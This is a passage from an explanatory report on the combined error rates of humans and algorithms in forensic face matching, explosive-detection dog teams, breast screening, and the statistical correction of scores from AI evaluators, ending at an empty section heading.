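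This shows that lower thresholds can be worthwhile in principle, but the model is a poor guide to how much harm they do. Lowering both the identification threshold (from 3 to 2) and the exclusion threshold by one point raised the share of innocent suspects convicted from 1.6% to 6.3%. About 90% of the convictions at the lower thresholds came from inconclusive answers, because in the model, half of the suspects whom the eyewitness identifies are convicted when the forensic result is inconclusive. Lower thresholds would do much less harm in a system that never convicted on such evidence.

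Thompson's practical objections are stronger. Examiners usually hear about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, whose account may be one-sided, and it is the court's job to weigh the whole case. He suggests that examiners who adjust their thresholds should at least disclose it. If examiners reported the strength of the evidence instead of a definite conclusion, they would not need a threshold, but context could still influence their judgement of its strength.

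Examiners can record a judgement before they see information that is relevant but potentially biasing, an approach called linear sequential unmasking. For example, the FBI and the Dutch police require examiners to analyse the latent print before they see the exemplar. For face searches, Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the algorithm's scores until the user has recorded a decision, then revealing them and documenting any change. The user may still give the scores too much weight, but a reviewer can see what they changed.

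Permanently hiding a score from the examiner may also keep it from the court, whereas the court can still hear about a hidden confession from other witnesses. If the algorithm detected something the examiner missed, that evidence is lost unless the laboratory combines the two results afterwards, for example by requiring both to support an identification.

Shuffling a candidate list also discards information. If the true source is on a list of 20, a random order puts an average of 9.5 strangers before it. An examiner who stops at the first apparent match and has a 0.2% chance of misidentifying each stranger would make a false identification about 2% of the time before reaching the source. On a ranked list, the source is often first, so this risk is close to zero. Examiners could avoid the risk by comparing all 20 candidates before deciding, but that takes longer. When the Dutch police were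 considering both hiding scores and shuffling lists, Gibb and Riemen called for more evidence on the effects.

Stewart and Kukucka also propose adding candidates who can't be the source, such as similar-looking people who died before the crime. Anyone who identifies one of them has made an error, so a laboratory could use these candidates to measure errors during ordinary work.

Recording a judgement first is easier with an AI evaluator, because a developer can run it once without the extra information and again with it in a separate session. When the verdicts differ, a person can check whether the second run found new evidence or only deferred to the extra information. In one of Brown and colleagues' tests, a note prompted Sonnet to look for an archived copy of a blocked web page, and the copy proved the agent's answer wrong. About a third of the helpful changes across the four evaluators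 involved a new check like this. A developer could keep those corrections and reject changes that rest on the note alone.

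## The accuracy of a person and an algorithm working together

When a person checks an algorithm's answers, some of their changes will correct errors and others will introduce new ones. Testing the person and the algorithm separately can't show which kind of change is more common.

Suppose an algorithm gets 77 of 1,000 comparisons wrong and a person working alone gets 200 wrong, and both must answer "same" or "different". If they never err on the same comparison, one of them is always right. The person would then make no errors by trusting the right answer in every disagreement, and 277 by trusting the wrong one every time. If the person's 200 errors include all 77 of the algorithm's, the combined total will be between 77 and 200. The separate error rates are the same in both cases.

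### A formula for the combined error rate

Two more numbers settle the matter. Let e be the algorithm's error rate, a the chance that the person accepts a wrong answer from it, and b the chance that the person overturns a right one. Then

combined error rate = e × a + (1 − e) × b

An algorithm with an error rate of 7.7% gives 77 wrong answers and 923 right ones in 1,000 comparisons. If, for illustration, the person accepts 60% of the wrong answers (a) and overturns 8% of the right ones (b), 46 of the algorithm's errors remain and the person adds 74 new ones. Together they make 120 errors, a rate of 12%, even though the person corrects 31 of the algorithm's mistakes.

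The combination beats the algorithm only if the person corrects more answers than they spoil, which means

b < e × (1 − a) / (1 − e)

Here the limit is about 3.3%. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by 12 to 1, so the person must be at least 12 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. In the example they are only five times as likely.

This requirement gets stricter as algorithms improve. The next table keeps a at 60% and b at 8% and changes only the algorithm.

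| Algorithm's error rate | Combined error rate | b must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23.6% | 17.1% |
| 7.7% | 12.0% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 8.1% | 0.04% |

A person who overturns 8% of an algorithm's right answers (b) and catches 40% of its wrong ones can improve a poor algorithm but would make a good one much worse. People would probably overturn fewer answers from a better algorithm, so b would fall below 8%. But to improve on an algorithm with an error rate of 0.1%, they would have to overturn fewer than one in 2,500 of its right answers while still catching 40% of the wrong ones.

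A forensic laboratory would need to do this calculation separately for mated and nonmated pairs, because a false identification usually does more harm than a wrong exclusion. Suppose an algorithm wrongly answers "same source" for 1% of nonmated pairs. If an examiner accepts 30% of those wrong answers, and changes one in 1,000 of the correct "different source" answers to an identification, the combined false positive rate is about 0.4%. Examiners can also answer "inconclusive", so the laboratory would have to record how often they do that when the algorithm is right and when it is wrong.

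Both a and b depend on how difficult the comparisons are and on when the person sees the algorithm's answer, so neither is a fixed trait of the person.

### Matching faces with an algorithm's help

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports this kind of test with a face recognition system. In it, 160 US adults judged 40 pairs of faces on their own and another 40 with the system's answer, "same" or "different", below each pair. The faces stayed on the screen until the participant responded. The system was wrong on two of the 40 pairs, and the researchers told participants that it was right 95% of the time. They also reanalysed data from 101 people in their earlier experiments, who had worked with a system that was right 97.6% of the time.

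Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, added time limits. Each of 129 US adults judged 78 pairs, half of them mismatched, in three blocks that showed the faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the system's answer and then gave a final one. The system's answers came from a real neural network that had matched all 78 pairs correctly. To test whether people could catch errors, the researchers reversed its answers on six pairs that had been especially close calls. They told participants the system's resulting accuracy, 92.3%.

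| Experiment | Person alone | Person with system | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiments, reanalysed | 75.8% | 85.0% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and colleagues | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| Hua and colleagues, 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 92.3% |
| Hua and colleagues, 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 92.3% |
| Hua and colleagues, 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 92.3% |

The system's help raised participants' average accuracy every time, by 9 to 15 percentage points, but their accuracy always stayed below the system's own. On average, participants would have done better by accepting every answer it gave.

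The counts that Hua and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of a and b. Participants accepted about 70% of the system's wrong answers and rejected about 17% of its right ones. Because right answers were much more common, those rejections caused about three-quarters of the final errors. The rest came from accepting the system's wrong answers, which is the popular worry about people deferring too readily to machines.

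Participants were also poor at judging when to defer to the system. They switched to its answer about half the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and about 40% of the time when it was wrong and they had been right. Their confidence seems to have mattered more than whether the system was right. Participants who had been guessing switched far more often than those who had felt sure, whichever answer was correct.

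Time pressure seems to have changed participants' willingness to defer to the system only slightly, although the paper's title suggests that hurried people rely on it more. Participants gave way in roughly 45% to 50% of disagreements under all three time limits. They changed their answers more often with 2 seconds (17.7% of comparisons) than with 10 (14.8%), but Hua and colleagues acknowledge that they had also made more mistakes at first and so disagreed with the system more often.

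The design probably made errors harder to catch than they would be in practice, because participants couldn't look at the faces again after seeing the system's answer. An examiner who disagrees with an algorithm can go back to the images. The estimate of a is also based on only six pairs.

### Trust and its limits

Of the 160 people in the 2024 experiment, 130 said beforehand that they trusted the system to help them. Their accuracy rose by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who didn't trust it. In the reanalysed data, people who said they would prefer a computer as a future partner gained 12.9 points, while those who preferred a human gained 5.6. They were asked after the task, so a good experience with the system may have caused the preference. Carragher and colleagues avoided this problem in the 2024 experiment by asking about trust first, but they didn't assign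 trust at random, so people who trusted the system may have differed from the rest in other ways.

In the formula, trust lowers b and raises a. When the system is accurate, the change in b matters more, so unsurprisingly, trusting people did better. But with complete trust, a is 100% and b is zero, so the combined error rate equals the algorithm's. To do better than the algorithm, a person must be able to tell its wrong answers from its right ones. A few participants reached 100% accuracy with the system's help, which means they rejected both of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. Some of them may have done this by luck, since there were only two errors to catch.

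### When mismatches are rare

Half the pairs in these experiments showed different people, whereas nearly every traveller at a border carries their own passport. In earlier research by the psychologists Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger, participants missed about 25% of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched and nearly 50% when only a tenth were.

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, tested whether an algorithm helps people when mismatches are rare. They showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, of which 16 were mismatched, and told them that about 10% would be. Participants judged each pair without help and then again with the output of a real system. One group of 54 saw the system's similarity score, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The researchers added no artificial errors, and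 the system was right about all 160 pairs. They told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate in previous tests.

Both groups improved by about the same amount, but nobody reached 100%. The system made no errors, so participants made mistakes with its help only by overturning right answers. The study therefore shows that b, the rate at which people overturn the system's right answers, can stay above zero even when they have been told the system is almost perfect. It can't show whether they would have caught a real error.

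People who saw only the algorithm's label were more inclined to answer "same" than people who saw its score. The label may not have caused this, because a third group that worked without the algorithm was about as inclined to answer "same" as the label group. More likely, seeing the score partly offset people's tendency to miss rare mismatches.

Most participants in these face-matching experiments were ordinary adults who had signed up through an online research platform, so almost none can have been trained examiners. Examiners are better at comparing faces, so they may catch more of an algorithm's errors and overturn fewer of its right answers. But they may also be more confident in their own judgement, which could make them overturn more. The main obstacle to applying these results to forensic work is that the experiments provide no estimate of a or b for examiners.

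### Averaging independent judgements

A laboratory can use statistical fusion so that a person doesn't have to weigh an algorithm's answer. The person and the algorithm each rate a pair without seeing the other's rating, and a formula, often a simple average, combines the two ratings.

*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) tested fusion with real experts. Participants included forensic examiners and super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. They took a proficiency test for forensic laboratories, rating 20 difficult pairs of faces on an 11-point scale. Thirteen pairs showed the same person and seven showed different people. The table gives each group's average area under the ROC curve, as a percentage.

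| Who judged the faces | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| 106 novices | 76.2% |
| 10 neural networks | 87.6% |
| 37 super-recognisers | 88.0% |
| 16 forensic examiners | 91.0% |
| 19 forensic laboratories, each giving a group answer | 97.4% |
| Averages of people and networks | 92% to 99% |

For the last row, the researchers averaged the ratings of two or three judges, with at least one human expert and one network in each group. These mixed averages almost always did better than averages of people alone or of networks alone. Averages of two or three human experts did about as well as the laboratories, whose answers came from teams of two to seven people.

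Fusion works because independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose two judges each have a skill, d′, of 2 and the random errors in their impressions of similarity have a correlation of r. Averaging their impressions leaves matching and non-matching pairs just as far apart on average but multiplies the variance by (1 + r)/2, so

d′ of the average = 2 × √(2 / (1 + r))

If the errors are independent, r is zero and d′ rises to 2.83. When half the pairs match and the judges must choose, this raises accuracy from 84% to 92%. If r is 0.5, accuracy rises only to 88%, and if r is 1, averaging doesn't improve accuracy at all. A person who has already seen the algorithm's score will tend to repeat its errors, which raises r.

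Judges of very different skill need different weights. A simple average of two independent judgements beats the better judge only if the weaker judge's d′ is at least 41% of the better one's. Participants in the time-limit experiment had a d′ of about 0.8 on their own, which is 28% of the system's 2.85. Averaging would have given an accuracy of about 90%, below the system's 92.3%, and the best possible weighting would have given only 93%. In the 2024 trust experiment, where people were more skilled, the best weighting would have given about 97%, but people working with that system reached 91.3%.

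These calculations are best cases because they assume bell-shaped distributions, independent errors, and a system that supplies a score instead of only a label. The errors in the time-limit experiment were probably not independent. Participants working alone correctly judged about 67% of the pairs that the system got right, but only about 45% of those it got wrong. Since the researchers had picked the network's closest calls as its errors, this suggests that pairs that are hard for a network also tend to be hard for people.

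Towler and colleagues found evidence of more useful differences. Among pairs showing different people, the networks tended to give lower similarity scores to those that humans found more alike, with an average correlation of −0.19, but there were only seven such pairs. Mueller and colleagues found positive correlations, from 0.27 to 0.43, between people's ratings and their network's scores for 16 mismatched pairs, though with so few pairs these weren't statistically significant either. How far people and algorithms make different mistakes probably depends on the algorithm and the images, so a laboratory would need to check this for its own system.

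The fusion results are also less precise than they look. The area under the curve is the chance that a judge rates a same-person pair higher than a different-people pair. The test had 13 pairs of one kind and seven of the other, which gives only 91 such comparisons, so the difference between 97% and 99% is about two comparisons. For their main results, Towler and colleagues also chose the networks that had performed best on the same 20 pairs. This probably inflated the mixed averages, although they report that almost all the networks gave similar results.

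A high area under the curve does not guarantee a low false positive rate, so a laboratory that used fusion would still have to choose a threshold for an identification and test it on new pairs. Averaging can also produce a dangerous error, because one very confident wrong rating can pull the average over the threshold even when the other judge has doubts. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were highly confident judgements that two different people were the same, while the examiners made no errors of that kind.

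Fusion can also work outside face recognition. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) reports that combined diagnoses from physicians and language models were more accurate than those from either physicians or models alone.

### Testing a dog and its handler

An explosive-detection dog works with a handler, who has to interpret its behaviour. The dog can miss an explosive or alert when there is none, and the handler can misread a dog that was right. In practice, the handler's call is the team's answer. Because the dog can't explain its responses, a black-box test of the whole team is a natural choice.

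*Explosive detection canines in the field* (Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 working dog-and-handler teams at an office building, a university and a prison in different parts of the US. Over two days at each site, the teams searched rooms, vehicles, parcels and luggage for six types of explosive hidden among distractors such as coffee and masking tape. The handlers didn't know how many explosives there were or where they were hidden. Some searches imitated real operations. Others followed a national certification standard, which requires a team to find at least 90% of the explosives and give false alerts on fewer than 10% of the other items.

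None of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day met the standard. The best team found 88% of the explosives with a false alert rate of 6%, and only eight found 70% or more. Karpinsky and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the length of the test and the difficulty of obtaining four of the six explosives for training.

Testing the dog and handler separately could have made the team look much more accurate. If a dog alerts to 90% of explosives and its handler correctly reads 90% of those alerts, the team finds only 81%, even though each member meets the standard. But a black-box result of 81% doesn't show whether the dog or the handler needs retraining.

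The test shows how easily a team's performance can change. At one site, where the researchers had taped the parcels shut, teams found one explosive 5% of the time on the first day and 67% on the second. Many handlers said they didn't normally train with closed boxes. At another site, where the boxes had no tape, teams found it 70% of the time on the first day. The evaluators told teams after each alert whether they were right, so the second day partly measured what they had learned on the first. This feedback is useful for training, but it makes the combined result harder to interpret as an error rate.

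The dogs also gave many false alerts to marker pens and anti-static bags. Trainers often use markers to label containers of explosives and store the explosives in such bags, so some dogs may have learned to respond to the packaging. An algorithm can learn the same kind of misleading cue from its training data, and a person who doesn't know this may be unable to correct for it.

The study's evaluators knew where the explosives were and may have unintentionally given hints to the handlers, who could have passed them on to their dogs. A test of people and algorithms could more easily avoid this weakness, because a computer can present comparisons without anyone in the room knowing the answers.

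### Evidence from other tasks

The largest meta-analysis of people working with generative AI finds the same pattern as the face-matching experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. This comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because the higher of two measured averages is more likely to be an overestimate. AI agents also did most of the searching and data extraction for the meta-analysis, and the human checks were small.

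*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 earlier experiments and found that the outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was better, but beat people by 0.46 where they were better. One group of researchers had tested two tasks using the same procedure and an AI with 73% accuracy. People alone identified birds with 81% accuracy and reached 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy and reached 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI achieved alone. Perhaps people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong. If so, trained examiners may gain more from an algorithm than the public does, at least until the algorithm clearly surpasses them.

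People may also need practice to learn when to trust an algorithm. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten had included conditions where participants learned the right answers as they went along. Combinations of a person and an AI tended to do better in those conditions, especially when the AI also explained its answers. The evidence is tentative because no study had compared people with and without such feedback. Examiners seldom get this feedback in casework.

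The strongest evidence from actual practice comes from breast screening. Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI (final results in *The Lancet*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas for them. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers and ordinary screening detected 73.8%, both with a specificity of 98.5%. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 cancers found between screenings per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which showed that screening with AI was no worse on this measure. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) reports that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

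MASAI tested a complete human-plus-AI system on real patients. Neither arm relied on AI alone, so the trial shows that AI can help radiologists, but not how much the radiologists added to the AI. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to fusion. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI risk score could send the case to a joint review even if neither had flagged it.

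## Measuring and correcting the errors of AI evaluators

Developers who test an AI evaluator often lack the certain ground truth of a fingerprint study. The evaluator may have to judge whether an answer is helpful or a comment is toxic, and the only standard is what people think. Its measured error rate therefore depends partly on where the developers got the answers they count as correct.

### Sources of ground truth

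Developers can check some answers mechanically, for example by running code against tests or comparing a multiple-choice answer with a key. This comes closest to a fingerprint of known origin, but the check has to test what the evaluator is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI evaluators grade two models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The evaluators saw each model's reasoning, but not the letter it had chosen, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler then compared their verdicts with whether the chosen letters were correct. An evaluator that rejected bad reasoning was therefore counted as wrong if the model had still picked the right letter.

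Other tasks need experts to supply the right answer. Developers of software that writes up medical consultations often compare its notes with clinicians' notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. Some of these may be defensible, since a concise note can leave things out. But using such notes as an answer key risks penalising software for recording a fact the clinician missed.

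Written criteria can make expert judgements more consistent. Fox and colleagues wrote a rubric for grading how serious a missing or wrong fact is. When an outside clinician applied it to 12 findings, nine grades matched the existing ones and the other three differed by one grade.

### When more than one rating is acceptable

Experts disagree on some items even when the criteria are clear, because those items have more than one reasonable reading. A sarcastic comment might be toxic on one reading and harmless on another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). Developers usually make each rater choose one label, combine the choices into a single "correct" label and count how often the AI evaluator agrees with it.

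Guerdan and colleagues separate the label a rater picks from the rater's response set, which contains every label the rater finds reasonable. If the options are "toxic" and "not toxic", then

share who pick "toxic" = share who accept only "toxic" + t × share who accept both

Here t is the chance that a rater who accepts both labels picks "toxic". If 30% of raters pick "toxic", then 30% may accept only that label while nobody accepts both. Alternatively, 10% may accept only "toxic" and 40% may accept both, with t equal to one half. The earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that forced choices alone can't distinguish such cases, even if raters never make mistakes.

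This can lead a developer to choose the wrong evaluator. Suppose that 60 of 100 comments are clear and 40 are ambiguous, and that human raters who must pick one label always call the ambiguous ones "not toxic". Evaluator A does the same but gets 12 of the clear comments wrong. Evaluator B gets every clear comment right but calls half of the ambiguous ones "toxic". A agrees with the human labels 88% of the time and B only 80%, so the developer picks A, even though 12% of its ratings are wrong and all of B's are acceptable.

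In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that, in the worst case, validation with forced choices selected an evaluator that performed 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. This effect is hard to estimate from existing data in which each rater gave only one label. For one such set of online comments in the earlier version, the researchers had to assume what share of the raters who hadn't chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. Raising that share from zero to 5% doubled the estimated proportion of toxic comments.

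A developer can avoid the problem by letting raters tick every label they find reasonable, or by adding an option for items where both labels are reasonable. Correcting the evaluator's score afterwards can't solve the problem, because the corrections below treat the human label as the truth.

### Correcting a raw score

Suppose that an evaluator marks a model's answers as correct or incorrect, and the developer reports the share marked correct. Let θ be the share that really are correct. With a sensitivity of q1 and a specificity of q0, the evaluator passes a share q1 of the correct answers and wrongly passes a share 1 − q0 of the incorrect ones, so

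expected raw score = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

If an evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers (q1 = 0.9) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (q0 = 0.7), a model that answers half of the questions correctly gets a raw score of 60%, with 45 points from correct answers and 15 from incorrect answers the evaluator accepts. A model with no correct answers would score 30%, and a perfect one would score 90%. The raw score overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. It also shrinks differences between models, since a true improvement of ten points raises the raw score by only six.

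Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (raw score + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

For a raw score of 60%, the correction gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6 = 50%, which is the true score. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for AI evaluators. On Chatbot Arena, a benchmark where people vote for the better of two models' responses, it brought the average bias in six models' win rates close to zero.

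### The cost of not knowing the error rates

Developers have to estimate q1 and q0 from a calibration set, a collection of items that have both a trusted label and the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator grades n answers and the calibration set contains m1 correct and m0 incorrect answers, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

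where p is the raw score. The first term is the uncertainty from grading a limited number of answers, and the other two come from the calibration set.

Suppose the evaluator in the example grades 1,000 answers and the calibration set has 100 of each kind. A developer who ignores the evaluator's errors would report 60% with a 95% interval of 57% to 63%, a narrow interval around a wrong estimate. The corrected interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Grading a million answers would hardly narrow it, because the calibration set alone adds about nine points of uncertainty either way.

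The divisor is the square of Youden's J, a measure of evaluator quality equal to q0 + q1 − 1. J is 1 for a perfect evaluator. When J is 0, the evaluator passes correct and incorrect answers equally often, so the raw score provides no information about accuracy. The next table keeps the true accuracy at 50% and uses the same sample sizes.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | 95% interval around the corrected score |
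|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.9 | ± 4.8 points |
| 90% | 90% | 0.8 | ± 6.5 points |
| 90% | 70% | 0.6 | ± 10.3 points |
| 70% | 70% | 0.4 | ± 17.7 points |
| 60% | 60% | 0.2 | ± 37.3 points |

A developer could also use only the human labels. If the 200 labelled answers are a random sample of the model's output, they give an interval of ± 6.9 points. That is narrower than the corrected interval for the evaluator with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, so using that evaluator makes the estimate less precise.

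Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected score is more precise than one based on the labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, and that is enough only when the model being evaluated is right half the time. None of the seven evaluators they examined on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The Chatbot Arena result may be partly due to its ground truth, since people can reasonably prefer either of two good answers and an evaluator can't predict which one a given voter will choose.

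In one example, about 200 labels produce an interval less than ten points wide. This case is unusually favourable because the corrected score is zero, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off. With the same evaluator and a model that is 50% accurate, an interval that narrow would require about 640 labels, even with an unlimited number of graded answers.

### Prediction-powered inference

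Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the evaluator's average verdict is from the average human label in the calibration set and subtracts the difference:

θ = raw score − (evaluator's pass rate − human pass rate, both in the calibration set)

If the evaluator passes 120 of the 200 calibration answers and people pass 100, the evaluator's pass rate is ten percentage points too high, so a raw score of 60% becomes 50% after correction.

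A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and lets the evaluator adjust them:

θ = human pass rate in the calibration set + λ × (raw score − evaluator's pass rate in the calibration set)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves out the evaluator's judgements. The analyst chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. For a poor evaluator, λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, whereas the Rogan-Gladen estimate becomes very unstable.

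Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate in large samples if the calibration answers are a random sample of the same data. Their formulas give these intervals for the running example of 1,000 graded answers and 200 human labels:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ± 10.3 points |
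| Human labels alone | ± 6.9 points |
| PPI | ± 6.8 points |
| PPI++ | ± 5.7 points |

Ordinary PPI barely improves on using the 200 human labels alone. With PPI++, those labels and the 1,000 verdicts are about as informative as 290 human labels. Unlimited verdicts would raise that only to 320, so this evaluator can reduce the human labelling needed by at most a little over a third.

### Which correction survives a change in the data

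Which estimator is better depends on whether the share of correct answers is the same in the calibration set and the data under test. Chen and colleagues prefer the PPI family because it is more precise when the shares match. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen estimate, despite its wider interval, because it stays accurate when they differ.

Suppose only 20% of the calibration answers are correct, perhaps because the developer added extra wrong answers to study the evaluator's mistakes. The evaluator in the example would pass 42% of them, which is 22 points too many, so PPI would subtract 22 points from a raw score of 60% and give 38%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate would still be 50%, because q1 and q0 don't depend on the share of calibration answers that are correct.

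An experiment in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) fits this explanation, although it tested a different method from PPI. That method converts an evaluator's scores into expected human ratings and, like PPI, needs representative calibration data. When the share of correct answers shifted, its estimates were off by up to 14 points, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. Without a shift, the score-conversion method's typical error was 0.9 points, compared with 3.2 for Rogan-Gladen.

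The Rogan-Gladen estimate is robust only to this one kind of change. It assumes that the evaluator is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers in both sets, which is doubtful when a new model replaces an old one. A better model probably makes subtler mistakes, and these are harder to catch. According to a formula in Fiedler's paper, using out-of-date error rates biases the corrected score by

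(θ × change in q1 − (1 − θ) × change in q0) / J

where J is calculated from the old rates. If specificity has fallen by ten points and half of the answers are correct, the corrected score is about eight points too high when J is 0.6 and 25 points too high when J is 0.2.

### A comparison that came out backwards

Developers usually want to know which of two models is better. Estimating the evaluator's error rates on one model's answers and using them for both would halve the labelling. Fiedler tested this shortcut on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key, by comparing Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The next table gives the results for biology questions with Mistral Large as the evaluator.

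| Estimate | Gemma | Qwen | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from Qwen's answers | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 |

The evaluator's J was 0.382 on Qwen's answers and 0.094 on Gemma's. It passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but 75% of Gemma's, so Gemma, the better model, looked worse. If the correction uses the same error rates for both models, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. This can enlarge a gap that points the wrong way but can never reverse it. Here it increased Qwen's false lead from 12.7 points to 33, with an interval that firmly excluded zero.

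Giving each model its own error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval for the gap then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, and the PPI++ interval (+5.9 to +23.7 points) still excluded the true gap.

Fiedler attributes the PPI++ result to poor evaluator quality. That can't be the whole explanation, because PPI++ gives a poor evaluator little weight, which should widen the interval without pushing the estimate in one direction. The calibration questions, a random third of the total, may have favoured Gemma more than the rest did. PPI++ exaggerated Gemma's lead by a similar amount with a second evaluator, Gemma 4 31B, as expected if the questions were responsible.

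The two evaluators also had the same estimated sensitivity, 74.6%, on Gemma's biology answers. Perhaps some of those answers contained so little reasoning that an evaluator had nothing to approve once Fiedler had removed the final letter. If so, the mismatch between the evaluators' task and the answer key caused part of the failure.

Fiedler recommends checking J separately for each model before sharing error rates. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference in J included zero. Gemma's true lead in mathematics was 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Qwen 8.9 points ahead, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6. PPI++ put Qwen 0.9 points ahead, with an interval that included the true gap. Separate labels for each model seem well worth collecting when the goal is to choose between models.

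*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a related estimate that allows the evaluator's error rates to vary between different kinds of output. A developer using it would still have to work out which kinds to separate.

### Omissions

Even for a single model, one pair of error rates can hide large differences between kinds of mistake. Fox and colleagues tested whether AI evaluators detect omissions in medical notes. In published audits of AI-written notes, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

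The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with one note they had checked against the consultation transcript and a copy with one error. They removed a fact in 298 copies and added or altered one in the other 202. They then tried eight versions of an evaluator based on a GPT model, varying the instructions on what to check, whether the output was a verdict or a score, and whether they ran it once or eight times.

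When the error was an addition or alteration, the evaluators preferred the sound note in 79% to 94% of pairs, with ties counted as half. For omissions, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. In ordinary use, an evaluator sees only one note. Tested this way, the version that did best on pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of sound ones, a difference small enough to be chance. On a separate set of clinical texts in which physicians had marked wrong statements, the same version caught 51% of the errors and flagged 10% of the correct texts.

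Fox and colleagues suggest that a question like "is anything missing?" gives the model no text to check. To address this, they had the evaluator list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes, and another caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. This is an improvement, but even the more sensitive version missed more than 60% of omissions.

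The eight original versions had no chance to reason before answering, which may have limited their performance. A Gemini model that did reason caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, though it was still much better at detecting additions and alterations. Fox works at Composo, whose own evaluator was among those tested and did little better than guessing on omissions.

People may not share this weakness. In an earlier study, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of errors, whether omissions or wrong statements. The task was different, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests a human reviewer could add most by looking for what a note leaves out.

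A difference this large can make the statistical corrections fail. Suppose that an evaluator passes 90% of sound notes, catches 50% of notes with a wrong statement and catches 10% of those with an omission. Its specificity is 42% if omissions make up 20% of the errors, as in the calibration set, but only 22% if they make up 70%, as in real use. When half of the real notes are flawed, the evaluator passes 84% of all notes. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the specificity from the calibration set, then estimates that 81% of the notes are sound, when the true figure is 50%.

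### High agreement with few errors found

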